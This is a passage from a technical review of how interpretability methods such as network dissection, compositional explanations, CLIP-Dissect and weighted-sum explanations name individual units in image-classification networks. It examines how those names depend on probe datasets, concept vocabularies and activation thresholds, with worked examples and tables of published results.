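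That figure is slightly higher than their own counts allow. A score of 0.91 means that at most 9 per cent of other images, or about 65,000, were above the threshold. Up to 1,241 Monarchs were above it too, so false alarms would make up about 98 per cent of the total. The percentage is this large mainly because other images outnumber Monarchs by 580 to 1. In a collection with equal numbers of each, about 92 per cent of the images above the same threshold would be Monarchs. The unit therefore carries a lot of information about Monarchs, even though it is a poor way to find them in ImageNet.

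A second problem with using the AlexNet results against network dissection is that Gale and colleagues measured selectivity for single ImageNet categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. A perfect dog detector would spread its top images over many breeds and score badly for each of them. A perfect detector of wheels or stripes would also score badly, even though the Broden names for all these units would be correct.

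The test on buses avoids this problem, because Gale and colleagues pooled ImageNet's three kinds of bus and chose units that network dissection had already named "bus". They tested all 49 bus units in one layer of each of three networks, not just the top-scoring unit from each, using 100,000 photographs, 300 of them of buses. All 49 responded more strongly to buses than to other things on average. For the best unit, 58 of the 100 most activating photographs showed a bus, almost 200 times the rate expected by chance. For many other units, few or none of the top 100 did.

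Network dissection's score, IoU, did not consistently predict how many buses appeared among a unit's top 100 photographs. In VGG-16, the two units with an IoU of 0.15 had 45 and 53 buses, and the two with an IoU of 0.04 had 12 and 8. But in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU had none, while one with a lower IoU had 58. Differences between the image collections may partly explain this. ImageNet also contains fire engines, minivans and trams, so a unit that responds to large, boxy vehicles could overlap well with the buses in Broden and still rank many other vehicles above the buses in ImageNet.

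## How much does the name depend on the list of concepts?

Network dissection can only name a unit with a label already assigned to pixels in the probe dataset. Zhou and colleagues warn that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden "will not score well for interpretability", even if a person would recognise the concept at once. Their warning covers units left without a name, but a unit can also get the wrong name because its concept is missing from the list. A wrong name is harder to notice because it looks like any other name.

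### Missing words

A small difference in IoU can decide whether a unit gets a name. Mu and Andreas examined a unit that fires on fences and other things with horizontal lines. Its best single concept is "boxing ring", with an IoU of 0.038. Network dissection would leave the unit unnamed because the cutoff is 0.04, but at 0.041 it would have labelled the unit a boxing ring detector. When Mu and Andreas allow three concepts, the best combination is "boxing ring OR corral OR bleachers", which scores 0.061. The ropes of a boxing ring, the rails of a corral and the rows of benches in bleachers have little in common except their horizontal lines.

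Something similar may have happened to the AlexNet unit that people called "horizontal lines" and network dissection called "crosswalk". Broden has texture words such as "striped", but its street photographs have outlines of crosswalks and no texture labels, so firing on a striped road doesn't raise a unit's score for "striped". If the unit responds to lines of any kind, "crosswalk" may just be the lined object whose outlines best match where it fires.

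Network dissection gave the name "chequered" to the unit that people linked to windows, even though Broden has the label "windowpane". The reason may be incomplete outlines rather than a missing word. The windows of a tall building form a grid, and an annotator who outlines the building may not outline every window. If the unit fires on windows that aren't outlined, its score for "windowpane" falls. Its score for "chequered" isn't affected, because that score uses only images with texture labels.

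### Words at the wrong level of detail

A list can also have a word that is related to what the unit detects but too narrow or too broad. Suppose a probe dataset has labels for cats, dogs and horses but not for animals. A unit fires on 1,000 pixels, and 800 of them belong to cats, dogs and horses.

| Word | Pixels with the label | Of these, pixels where the unit fires | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 900 | 320 | 320/1,580 = 0.20 |
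| Dog | 900 | 280 | 280/1,620 = 0.17 |
| Horse | 600 | 200 | 200/1,400 = 0.14 |
| Animal (not on the list) | 2,400 | 800 | 800/2,600 = 0.31 |

The unit gets the name "cat" because it happens to cover 40 more pixels of cats than of dogs. If the list included "animal", that name would score much higher and describe the unit much better.

The opposite mistake, a name that is too broad, depends on how much area the broad concept covers. Suppose another unit responds to cats, with 600 of its 1,000 firing pixels on cats and the rest on their surroundings, and the list has "animal" but not "cat". If animals cover 2,400 pixels, the unit's IoU for "animal" is 600/2,800 = 0.21, so it gets that name. If animals covered 20,000 pixels, the IoU would be 600/20,400 = 0.03, and the unit would get no name.

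### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much names change with the probe dataset. They took a ResNet-18 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene and dissected the 512 units just before its classifier, once with ADE20K (the ADE collection in Broden) and once with Pascal. Their version of ADE20K has 19,733 images and their version of Pascal has 10,103, both with labels for objects and parts.

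The two names had little to do with each other for about half of the 123 units that had a name in both runs (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix).

| Unit | Name with ADE20K | IoU | Name with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 465 | crosswalk | 0.097 | road | 0.047 |
| 185 | chair | 0.077 | horse | 0.153 |
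| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | television | 0.086 |

For units 9 and 465, the two names differ mainly in level of detail, but for units 185, 257 and 446, they are unrelated. The comparison leaves out the other 389 units, which lacked a name in at least one run, so it can't show how often changing the dataset removes a name.

Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected one possible explanation, that units such as 185 are polysemantic and respond to both chairs and horses, with each dataset revealing only one of the two. They scored each of the 69 units for both of its names, and only 7 passed the cutoff of 0.04 for both.

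This check seems weaker than they suggest, because a unit gets a low IoU for any rare concept, however reliably the unit responds to it. The two collections differ a lot in which concepts are rare. For example, dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal images but 0.5 per cent of ADE20K images. A unit that responds to both dogs and sofas could easily fail the cutoff for "dog" on ADE20K, so the low scores are compatible with the units being polysemantic but don't show that they are.

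The photographs and the word lists changed together, so the experiment can't directly separate their effects. But the unit-by-unit names listed by Ramaswamy and colleagues show that missing words are only part of the cause. Unit 185 changes from "chair" to "horse", even though Pascal has the label "chair" and another unit gets that name from it. Unit 248 changes from "bed" to "television", though Pascal also has the label "bed".

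Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the images while keeping the concepts the same. They used TCAV, which trains a classifier on a layer's activations to find the direction, or weighted mixture of units, that best separates images with a concept from images without it. For each of 32 concepts, they found one direction using ADE20K images and another using Pascal images, then compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was below 0.1, even though each direction separated images from its own dataset well. This is evidence that the choice of images matters as well as the choice of concepts. However, a layer with hundreds of units probably has many directions that separate the same images about equally well, so some of the disagreement might arise even with very similar images.

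Pascal images of bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20K show whole rooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured which dataset was closer to the network's training data by retraining the network's last layer on each one to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7 per cent of the predictions with ADE20K and 63.7 per cent with Pascal. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the training data. For this network, that favours the ADE20K names, though not by a wide margin.

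### Which findings survive a change of dataset

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, concede that specific names depend on the probe dataset but argue that general findings don't. Their method divides each unit's activations into five ranges and finds a formula of up to three concepts for each range. With ADE20K, the average IoUs from the lowest range to the highest were 0.27, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09. With Pascal, for 50 randomly chosen units, they were 0.28, 0.15, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09.

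That is a close match, which supports their claim about how scores vary. Other averages changed more. La Rosa and colleagues also report how often a unit fires on its named concept in images that contain it. For the names that network dissection gives, this averaged 58 per cent with ADE20K and 25 per cent with Pascal.

The list of concepts probably explains much of this gap. La Rosa and colleagues note that most of the names network dissection gave from ADE20K were scenes, whose labels cover the whole photograph. A unit that fires anywhere in a photograph of a kitchen therefore fires inside the area labelled "kitchen". Their version of Pascal had only colours, objects and parts, so no unit could get a scene name.

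Ramaswamy and colleagues also used ADE20K with a ResNet-18, but with labels for objects and parts, and got names such as "sofa", "mountain" and "car". A reader would conclude from one study that this kind of layer mostly detects scenes, and from the other that it mostly detects objects. The mix of detector types changes with the dataset, although the way scores fall from range to range seems to stay the same.

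### Broader words from a hierarchy

Adding concepts to Broden by hand takes a lot of work, because people have to outline each one pixel by pixel. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), add concepts without new outlines. They link Broden's object labels to WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a cat is a feline, a feline is a carnivore and a carnivore is an animal. The mask for "animal" then contains every pixel labeled as any kind of animal. In the example with cats, dogs and horses, this supplies the missing row of the table, and the unit gets the name "animal".

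The hierarchy increased the number of object concepts from 672 to 1,177. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the added words made up more than half of the distinct concepts that units matched by IoU, even with a low cutoff. That figure probably overstates the gain, since it includes every concept above the cutoff, not just each unit's best. If dogs were the only canines with labels, "dog" and "canine" would have identical masks and scores, so a single dog detector would add both to the count.

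A hierarchy can combine cats and dogs into animals, but it can't divide dogs into breeds that nobody outlined in the images. The mask for a broad word also inherits every gap in the narrower labels, so a unit that fires on an unlabelled animal loses credit for "animal" too. WordNet itself has gaps. La Rosa and Gilpin found in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* that it offers no useful way to merge "cushion" with "pillow".

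Ramaswamy and colleagues propose removing words from the list instead, so that explanations use only concepts that are easy to learn. They trained a simple classifier for each Broden concept on the features of a ResNet-18 and measured how well it ranked images with the concept above images without it. On a scale that corrects for how common each concept is, the median was 7.6 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for the 365 scene categories. They argue that a network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising bathtubs if bathtubs are harder to learn. This matters less for the names of units than for explanations of a network's predictions, because a unit's name indicates only that its activations overlap with the concept. Dropping hundreds of words would also leave more units without a suitable name.

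### Masks for any word

La Rosa and Gilpin go further and replace the annotators with CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary text. A user types a list of concepts, and CAT-Seg draws the masks. Bau and colleagues had already used a segmentation network in 2020, but it could only outline concepts it was trained on. The user can sort the words into groups, such as bird species, body parts and colours, and CAT-Seg assigns every pixel the most likely word within each group. The method then searches for the formula whose mask best overlaps the unit's activations, as it would with masks drawn by people.

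La Rosa and Gilpin tested whether the masks are good enough by using ADE20K's own labels as the word list, so that only the source of the masks changed. They examined 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. In the highest activation range, the average IoU was 0.079 with CAT-Seg's masks and 0.070 with human-annotated ones. The standard deviation was 0.044 for both, so the gap is small compared with the differences between units. Four other segmentation models gave averages between 0.064 and 0.082.

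The higher average supports La Rosa and Gilpin's claim that switching to a model causes no significant loss of quality by this measure. It doesn't show that CAT-Seg draws better masks than people do, because each set of formulas is scored against its own masks. If a model's outlines are smoother than a person's, they may fit a unit's blurry activations better without being more accurate.

The formulas themselves often changed. In the highest range, the two approaches shared only 56 per cent of their concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin found several causes:

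- CAT-Seg sometimes mislabels things. It often called vertical tanks arcade machines, for example. These errors are easy to spot by looking at the images.
- The masks sometimes put a boundary between concepts in a different place. One unit got "CD player" from the human masks and "video player" from CAT-Seg's, though both words probably referred to the same sort of device. Mountains and hills caused similar trouble.
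- The list sometimes had no word for what the unit responded to, such as a visual pattern, so each approach settled on a different substitute.

By La Rosa and Gilpin's count, differences in level of detail affected 12 per cent of all concepts. Another 17 per cent were pairs that appeared together in more than half of the images behind the formula, and 19 per cent were pairs that rarely or never did. They attribute the last two groups to the limits of the list of concepts. This is a lot of disagreement, given that both approaches used the same list.

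Typed words are attractive mainly because they work where no masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin tested them on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species, probing it with its own bird photographs. For comparison, they also probed the network with ADE20K and its human masks. With ADE20K, some units matched "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are high for this literature, but the names are useless for understanding how the network tells birds apart. In the highest range, the average IoU was 0.077 with typed words and 0.052 with ADE20K.

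One hundred people also judged formulas from both networks on a scale from 1 (none of the concepts) to 5 (all of them). "Aligned" concepts appear in at least some of the places where the unit fires, "precise" ones have the right level of detail, and "relevant" ones help with the network's task. The fixed-vocabulary model is a segmentation network that can outline only the concepts it was trained on.

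| Network | Source of the masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | People | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Fixed-vocabulary model | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | CAT-Seg | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | People (ADE20K images) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Fixed-vocabulary model | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | CAT-Seg | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

On the scene network, CAT-Seg's formulas scored within about 0.2 points of those from human masks. The large gap is in relevance for the bird network, where CAT-Seg scored 4.30 and the human masks 1.51. Part of this gap comes from the design, since La Rosa and Gilpin wrote a word list for birds, while ADE20K's labels include a lot of furniture. The fixed-vocabulary model had the best alignment score on birds, probably because its vocabulary included "bird", a label that is nearly always true and tells the reader almost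 nothing.

Users can also revise the list after seeing the results. One unit in the scene network seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but ADE20K has no labels for these. The unit's formula included "trade name" instead and had an IoU of 0.093. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words and redrew the masks, the new words appeared in the formula and the IoU rose. They argue that a user can't force a false name on a unit this way, because a word that fits badly will score lower than the existing ones.

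This is mostly right, but a higher score after such a repair is weak evidence. If the old masks stay the same, adding words can never lower the best score. The user also chooses the new words by looking at the same images the method then uses to compute the score. Testing the repaired formula on new photographs would be more convincing. In practice the old masks may change too. Each pixel gets only one word per group, so labeling pixels "shop window" may take them away from "windowpane" and change the names of other units.

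### Names without masks

Other methods don't use outlines. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to score how well each probe image fits each word on a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It averages the unit's activation map for each image into a single number. It then names the unit with the word that CLIP associates most strongly with the images that activate it, penalizing words that fit most images. The images need no labels, and the method can name every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50 in about 4 minutes.

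Oikarinen and Weng's method takes the words and the images as separate inputs, so they could change one without changing the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues couldn't do this with network dissection. Oikarinen and Weng named units in the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit stands for one category, so the correct name is known. A language model scored how similar each name was to the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match.

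| Probe images | Word list | Similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Broden's concepts | 0.420 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.416 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 words | 0.470 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.526 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet's category names | 0.975 |
| Broden | 20,000 words | 0.395 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs of objects) | 20,000 words | 0.366 |

The name depends on both the list of words and the images. Replacing Broden's concepts with 20,000 words raised the similarity by about 0.11, while replacing ImageNet photographs with Broden's lowered it by about 0.13. Adding the correct names to the list raised it the most. Without them, even 20,000 words left a large gap, partly because a list of single words can't include a category name such as "sea lion". The units in this comparison are also the easiest to name, since each has a single correct answer, and units in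 the middle of a network may have none.

CLIP-Dissect averages a unit's activation map, which discards where in the image the unit fires. In a map with 49 locations, a unit that is 49 at one location and 0 elsewhere has an average of 1, and so does a unit that is 1 everywhere. CLIP-Dissect treats the two the same, although the first might be firing on a lamp and the second on the whole bedroom. If lamps and beds usually appear together, the method has little basis for choosing between them. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that it sometimes gives a broader concept than the unit warrants. When both methods used Broden's images and words, CLIP-Dissect named 58 per cent of 267 last-layer units correctly, against 44 per cent for network dissection. But a last-layer unit produces one number per image, so network dissection had no location information to use.

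MILAN, another method from 2022, writes a free description instead of choosing from a list. As Oikarinen and Weng explain, its developers collected human descriptions of the images that most activate various units and trained a model to produce similar descriptions for new units. This requires a new kind of human labelling, and the resulting captions have no outlines to check them against. Oikarinen and Weng, who developed a competing method, found that MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong.

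A long list doesn't guarantee varied names either. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), CLIP-Dissect used a list of 20,000 words but gave 64 hidden units only 22 different names on ADE20K images. Some of those units may respond to the same things, while others may differ in ways that averaging over the whole image removes.

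## How much does the name depend on the thresholds?

Network dissection has two numerical settings, both chosen by convention. The activation threshold keeps the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations, and the detection cutoff is an IoU of 0.04. Changing the cutoff adds or removes names but never changes which concept ranks first for a unit. The activation threshold determines the unit's mask, so changing it can replace one name with another.

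### The detection cutoff

An IoU of 0.04 is a loose match. If a unit fires on 1,000 pixels and a concept covers 1,000, the two masks need to share only 77 pixels to pass the cutoff, because 77/(1,000 + 1,000 − 77) = 0.04. The other 923 pixels where the unit fires can show something other than the concept.

Real units often score close to this level. La Rosa and colleagues ran network dissection on three networks trained on scenes and found an average best IoU of 0.05 in ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161 and 0.03 in AlexNet, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. The cutoff therefore falls near the middle of the scores, and moving it to 0.03 or 0.05 would probably change whether many units count as concept detectors. In ResNet-18, an average of only 14 per cent of the pixels where a unit fired belonged to the concept it was named after.

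Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a different cutoff would change the number of detectors in every network, but they report that "relative orderings remain stable". If ResNet-152 has more detectors than AlexNet at one cutoff, it also has more at another. This is a reasonable defence of their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether a particular unit detects lamps, because the answer can still depend on whether the unit scores 0.039 or 0.041.

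La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a practical reason to have some cutoff. Their algorithm finds the formula with the highest possible IoU for a unit, and it can become much slower when that IoU is below 0.04, because many combinations of concepts then have similar scores. The choice of label is then close to arbitrary, since many others fit almost as well. But scores presumably bunch together gradually as the IoU falls, so this is a reason to distrust low scores in general and doesn't justify a cutoff of exactly 0.04.

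### How the activation threshold limits the possible names

The size limit from the lamp example determines which concepts can pass the cutoff at all. If $u$ is the share of pixels where the unit fires and $c$ the share that a concept covers, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(u, c)}{\max(u, c)}$$

With $u$ = 0.5 per cent, a concept can pass the 0.04 threshold only if $c$ is between 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 per cent and 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 per cent. A unit can never get the name of a concept outside this range, even if it responds to that concept perfectly.

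If the unit fires on 5 per cent of pixels instead, the lower limit rises to 0.2 per cent and the upper limit disappears, because 5 per cent divided by 0.04 is more than 100 per cent.

Like the scores, these shares apply only within the images labelled for the concept's category. For example, an average object appears in 491 images. If it covers 1 per cent of each, its total area is about 5 whole photographs, or 0.008 per cent of Broden's 63,305 images, which is below the window. But if only 20,000 of those images had object labels, its share would be 0.025 per cent, just inside the window. The unit's share can change too. A unit that fires on 0.5 per cent of all pixels might fire on 1 per cent of the pixels in images with object labels, which would shift its window for objects to between 0.04 and 25 per cent.

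The average share can be estimated directly for three of Broden's categories. Scene and texture labels cover whole images, so if each image has one such label, the average scene covers 1/468 of the scene images and the average texture 1/47 of the texture images. Every pixel has one of eleven colour labels, so the average colour covers 1/11 of the pixels. The table assumes that the unit fires on the same share of pixels in every category.

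| Category | Average share per concept | Highest possible IoU, unit firing on 0.5% | Highest possible IoU, unit firing on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.21% | 0.427 | 0.043 |
| Texture | 2.1% | 0.235 | 0.426 |
| Colour | 9.1% | 0.055 | 0.550 |

At the usual threshold, a unit that fired only on pixels of one average colour would barely pass the cutoff. At a threshold of 5 per cent, a unit that covered every image of one average scene would also barely pass. Individual concepts can differ a lot from these averages, and a rare colour such as pink can presumably score much higher than a common one such as grey.

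The activation threshold also determines how hard it is to pass the cutoff by chance. If a unit fired independently of a concept, the masks would share a fraction $u \times c$ of all pixels. To reach an IoU of 0.04, they must share 0.04($u$ + $c$)/1.04. With $u$ = 0.5 per cent, this is at least 8 times the chance level for every concept in the window, so a score of 0.04 is better evidence than it looks.

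With $u$ = 5 per cent, the detection cutoff no longer rules out chance matches with large concepts. A concept that covers a sixth of the pixels would overlap with a randomly firing unit on 0.83 per cent of pixels, which gives an IoU of 0.83/(5 + 16.67 − 0.83) = 0.04, equal to the cutoff. Any larger concept would pass by chance. Lowering the activation threshold would therefore require raising the detection cutoff as well.

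### What happens when the threshold moves

A lower threshold can change a unit's name. The lamp unit from the earlier example fired on 500 of 100,000 pixels. Suppose a lower threshold makes it fire on 5,000, including 320 of the 400 lamp pixels and 3,500 of the 10,000 ceiling pixels.

| | Firing on 0.5% of pixels | Firing on 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| IoU for "lamp" | 120/780 = 0.154 | 320/5,080 = 0.063 |
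| IoU for "ceiling" | 300/10,200 = 0.029 | 3,500/11,500 = 0.304 |
| Name | lamp | ceiling |

The unit hasn't changed, and its mask now covers more of the lamps than before. But the mask is now so much larger than the lamps that even if it covered them completely, the IoU for "lamp" would be only 400/5,000 = 0.08.

La Rosa and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold on 100 real units by widening the range from the top 0.5 per cent of activations to the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and finding the best formula for each range. Wider ranges gave more colour labels and fewer object labels. They then repeated the test with ranges that started from the lowest activations.

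The size limit predicts the result for colours, but La Rosa and colleagues doubt that size explains the changes, partly because colours and objects have similar average areas yet move in opposite directions. This reason is not convincing if, as seems likely, they mean the area within a single photograph. IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset, and because the same pixels are divided among only eleven colours but hundreds of objects, the average colour must cover far more in total than the average object.

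Their other reason is better. Ranges of equal size gave different mixes of labels depending on whether they started from the highest or the lowest activations. A limit that depends only on the size of the mask can't produce this difference. They conclude that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation. That seems right, although the pixels with low activations could also differ for a more ordinary reason, such as lying around the edges of whatever causes the high ones.

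### Five ranges instead of one

If a unit's response depends on the level of activation, a label for the top 0.5 per cent describes only part of it. This is why La Rosa and colleagues use five activation ranges. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, has four steps:

1. Collect all of the unit's non-zero activations over the probe dataset.
2. Divide them into five groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with five values, assigns each activation to the nearest one, replaces each value with the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
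3. Take the smallest and largest activation in each group as the limits of a range.
4. For each range, make a mask of the pixels whose activation is between the limits, and search for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU.

This method is the same as Mu and Andreas's when it uses a single range covering the top 0.5 per cent of activations. If its formulas are also limited to one concept, it is the same as network dissection.

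K-means groups activations by value, so the ranges can hold very different numbers of pixels. If most of a unit's activations are between 0 and 1 and a few reach 20, the lowest range will contain most of the pixels.

La Rosa and colleagues chose clustering because cutting the activations at fixed percentiles can split the response to one concept, such as cars, between two ranges, so that neither matches cars well. K-means could also split a concept this way, since it uses only the activation values, not the concept labels. La Rosa and colleagues accept that the labels depend heavily on the ranges and suggest developing a clustering algorithm designed for the purpose. The number of ranges seems to matter less than where they start and end. With 10 or 15 ranges instead of five, fewer than 30 per cent of the labels were new, and the scores were slightly lower.

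More recent work has mostly kept these conventions. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* still scores formulas cluster by cluster. La Rosa and Gilpin list the top 0.5 per cent and clustering as the two usual ways to choose a range, and use the top 0.5 per cent in their main experiments.

### Default labels

In the ResNet-18, the average IoU is highest for the lowest activations, but the labels for that range do not seem to be the most accurate. They were mostly combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few appeared for many units.

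La Rosa and colleagues then applied the method to untrained networks, whose units can't have learned any concepts. Every range got labels of this kind. They call these default labels, because the search returns them when activations are random. They call a range with a default label unspecialised.

The table gives the average IoU for each range and the share of units whose label was a default. Both networks were trained on scenes. The ResNet-18 layer ends with ReLU, so its activations can't be negative, while the DenseNet-161 layer has no ReLU.

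| Range | ResNet-18: average IoU | ResNet-18: default labels | DenseNet-161: average IoU | DenseNet-161: default labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 0.14 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.26 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.26 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.20 | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 0.11 | 5% |

Activations near zero explain the pattern in both networks, because the range around zero has the most default labels. With ReLU, this is the lowest range. Without ReLU, a unit can also have strongly negative activations, so the range around zero falls in the middle.

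The range with the most default labels also has the highest IoU, or ties for it. The high scores in these ranges probably reflect the size of the masks. If a unit's mask covers a random third of all pixels and a formula covers half, they share a sixth, and the IoU is (1/6)/(1/3 + 1/2 − 1/6) = 0.25. That is almost the average for the lowest range in ResNet-18, even though the unit and the formula are unrelated. IoUs from different ranges are therefore not comparable, and 0.09 in the highest range can be much stronger evidence for a label than 0.27 in the lowest.

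Some units had labels that were partly default and partly specific. They made up no more than 3 per cent of units in any range of ResNet-18, but reached 17 per cent in the fourth range of DenseNet-161. La Rosa and colleagues suspect that they occur when k-means misplaces the boundary between two ranges.

An unspecialised range may still affect the network's output. La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how many of the network's predictions changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7 per cent of predictions, and masking each of the others changed between 11.6 and 13.8 per cent. Masking the top 0.5 per cent of activations changed 12.9 per cent. A label for the top range therefore leaves out activations that the network uses, including some that have no meaningful label. The ranges contain unequal numbers of activations, so these figures don't show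 which activations matter most individually.

### Progressive specialisation

Above the ranges with default labels, the labels in ReLU layers often become more specific as the activation rises, which La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialisation. Lower ranges tend to match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones match particular objects. Their example is unit 455 in ResNet-18, which responds to streets in all of its specialised ranges, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. Other units have unrelated labels in different ranges.

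They also noticed that the lower activations tend to surround the objects that cause the higher ones. This might mean that the unit responds weakly to an object's typical surroundings and strongly to the object itself.

However, some of this pattern would appear even in a unit that responds only to the object, because the method enlarges the activation map. Suppose one location in the map of the last layer has the value 20 and its neighbour has 0. In the enlarged map, the values fall steadily from 20 to 0 across the 32 pixels between them. If each of the five ranges is 4 wide, each covers a strip about 6 pixels wide. Every strong response to a street therefore has rings of weaker activation around it, and those rings will often lie on buildings or sky. One could check for this effect by scoring the lower ranges only on photographs where the unit never reaches a higher range.

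### How much of a unit's effect comes from its highest activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the importance of high activations more directly. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and removed its units one at a time by setting their activations to zero. For each photograph, they recorded the change in accuracy and the change in loss, which is a penalty for giving the correct category a low probability. They expressed both as fractions of the network's total and combined them into the unit's impact on that photograph:

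$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

The impact is positive if the unit helps the network with photograph $x$ and negative if it hurts. They then ranked the photographs by the unit's average activation and calculated how much of its total impact, ignoring sign, came from the top-ranked ones.

| Share of photographs, most activating first | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last group of layers |
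|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The first row corresponds to the 15 photographs that MILAN uses to describe a unit, and the second to the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses. The top 0.2 per cent of photographs account for about 8 times their proportional share of the impact, and 10 times in the last group of layers, but there are so few of them that nearly all of the impact comes from the other photographs.

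The measure may exaggerate how much the low activations matter. Because it ignores the sign of each change in loss, tiny changes add up over thousands of photographs even if increases and decreases are about equally common. A measure less prone to this might count only photographs where removing the unit changes the predicted category.

The table also has no figure for network dissection, which selects the top 0.5 per cent of locations rather than of photographs. In a map of 7 by 7 locations, 0.5 per cent is an average of 0.245 locations per photograph, so the firing locations could be spread over anywhere from 0.5 to 24.5 per cent of the photographs. Oikarinen and Weng argue that network dissection has a similar problem to the other methods, and the masking experiment by La Rosa and colleagues supports them, but the size of the problem is unclear.

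### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit without choosing a range of activations. They predict the activation itself as a weighted sum of concept probabilities. If a unit's description is "3 × dog + 1 × snow", and a photograph has a 90 per cent probability of showing a dog and a 20 per cent probability of showing snow, the predicted activation is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9.

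To find the weights, they first estimate the probability that each concept appears in each photograph. One version of the method uses the dataset's own labels, and the other uses SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, matches images with text. They then fit the weights on 70 per cent of the photographs, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Finally, they build a short description by repeatedly adding the concept that most improves the prediction. They stop at ten concepts or when another would raise the correlation with the real activations by less than 0.02. In the last group of layers of ResNet-50, the average description had between four and five concepts.

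They tested the descriptions by using them to predict activations on photographs not used for fitting. A different SigLIP model estimated which concepts were present, so that the same model didn't both write and grade the descriptions. The correlation score compares the predicted activations with the real ones. To compute the replacement score, they put the predictions into the network in place of the real activations. The score is 1 if the network's loss stays the same for every photograph, and 0 if the predictions do no better than always using the unit's average activation.

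| Method | Correlation, ResNet-50 (objects) | Correlation, ResNet-18 (scenes) | Replacement score, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 0.124 | 0.204 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.156 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.221 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, dataset labels | 0.292 | 0.339 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.437 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums have about twice the correlation of the best earlier method. Some of this advantage comes from the test itself, because the weighted sums can use up to ten concepts while the other methods give a single description, and because they fit the same kind of quantity that the test measures. The similarity between the two SigLIP models also helped. When Oikarinen and Weng graded the descriptions with a CLIP model instead, the correlation for the SigLIP version on ResNet-50 fell from 0.377 to 0.296, though it was still the highest.

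The replacement scores are low for every method. Even the best description recovers only about 7 per cent of the difference in the network's loss between using the unit's real activations and replacing them with a constant. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the difficulty is that many units have no simple description.

Weighted sums can reveal roles that a unit's top activations don't show. Unit 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, but the earlier methods found only the snow. Unit 140 responds to birds at every activation level, though the kind of bird varies with the level.

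The method of La Rosa and colleagues could also separate the two roles of unit 136, but Oikarinen and Weng object that five ranges with three concepts each leave the reader with 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways. The criticism is fair, although readers can ignore the default labels. But weighted sums can't express a response to dogs only when they are in snow, because they add the same amount for snow whether or not there is a dog in the picture. Like CLIP-Dissect, the weighted-sum method also ignores where in the photograph the unit fires, which, as Oikarinen and Weng note, makes it harder to explain units in lower layers.

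### Scoring without an activation threshold

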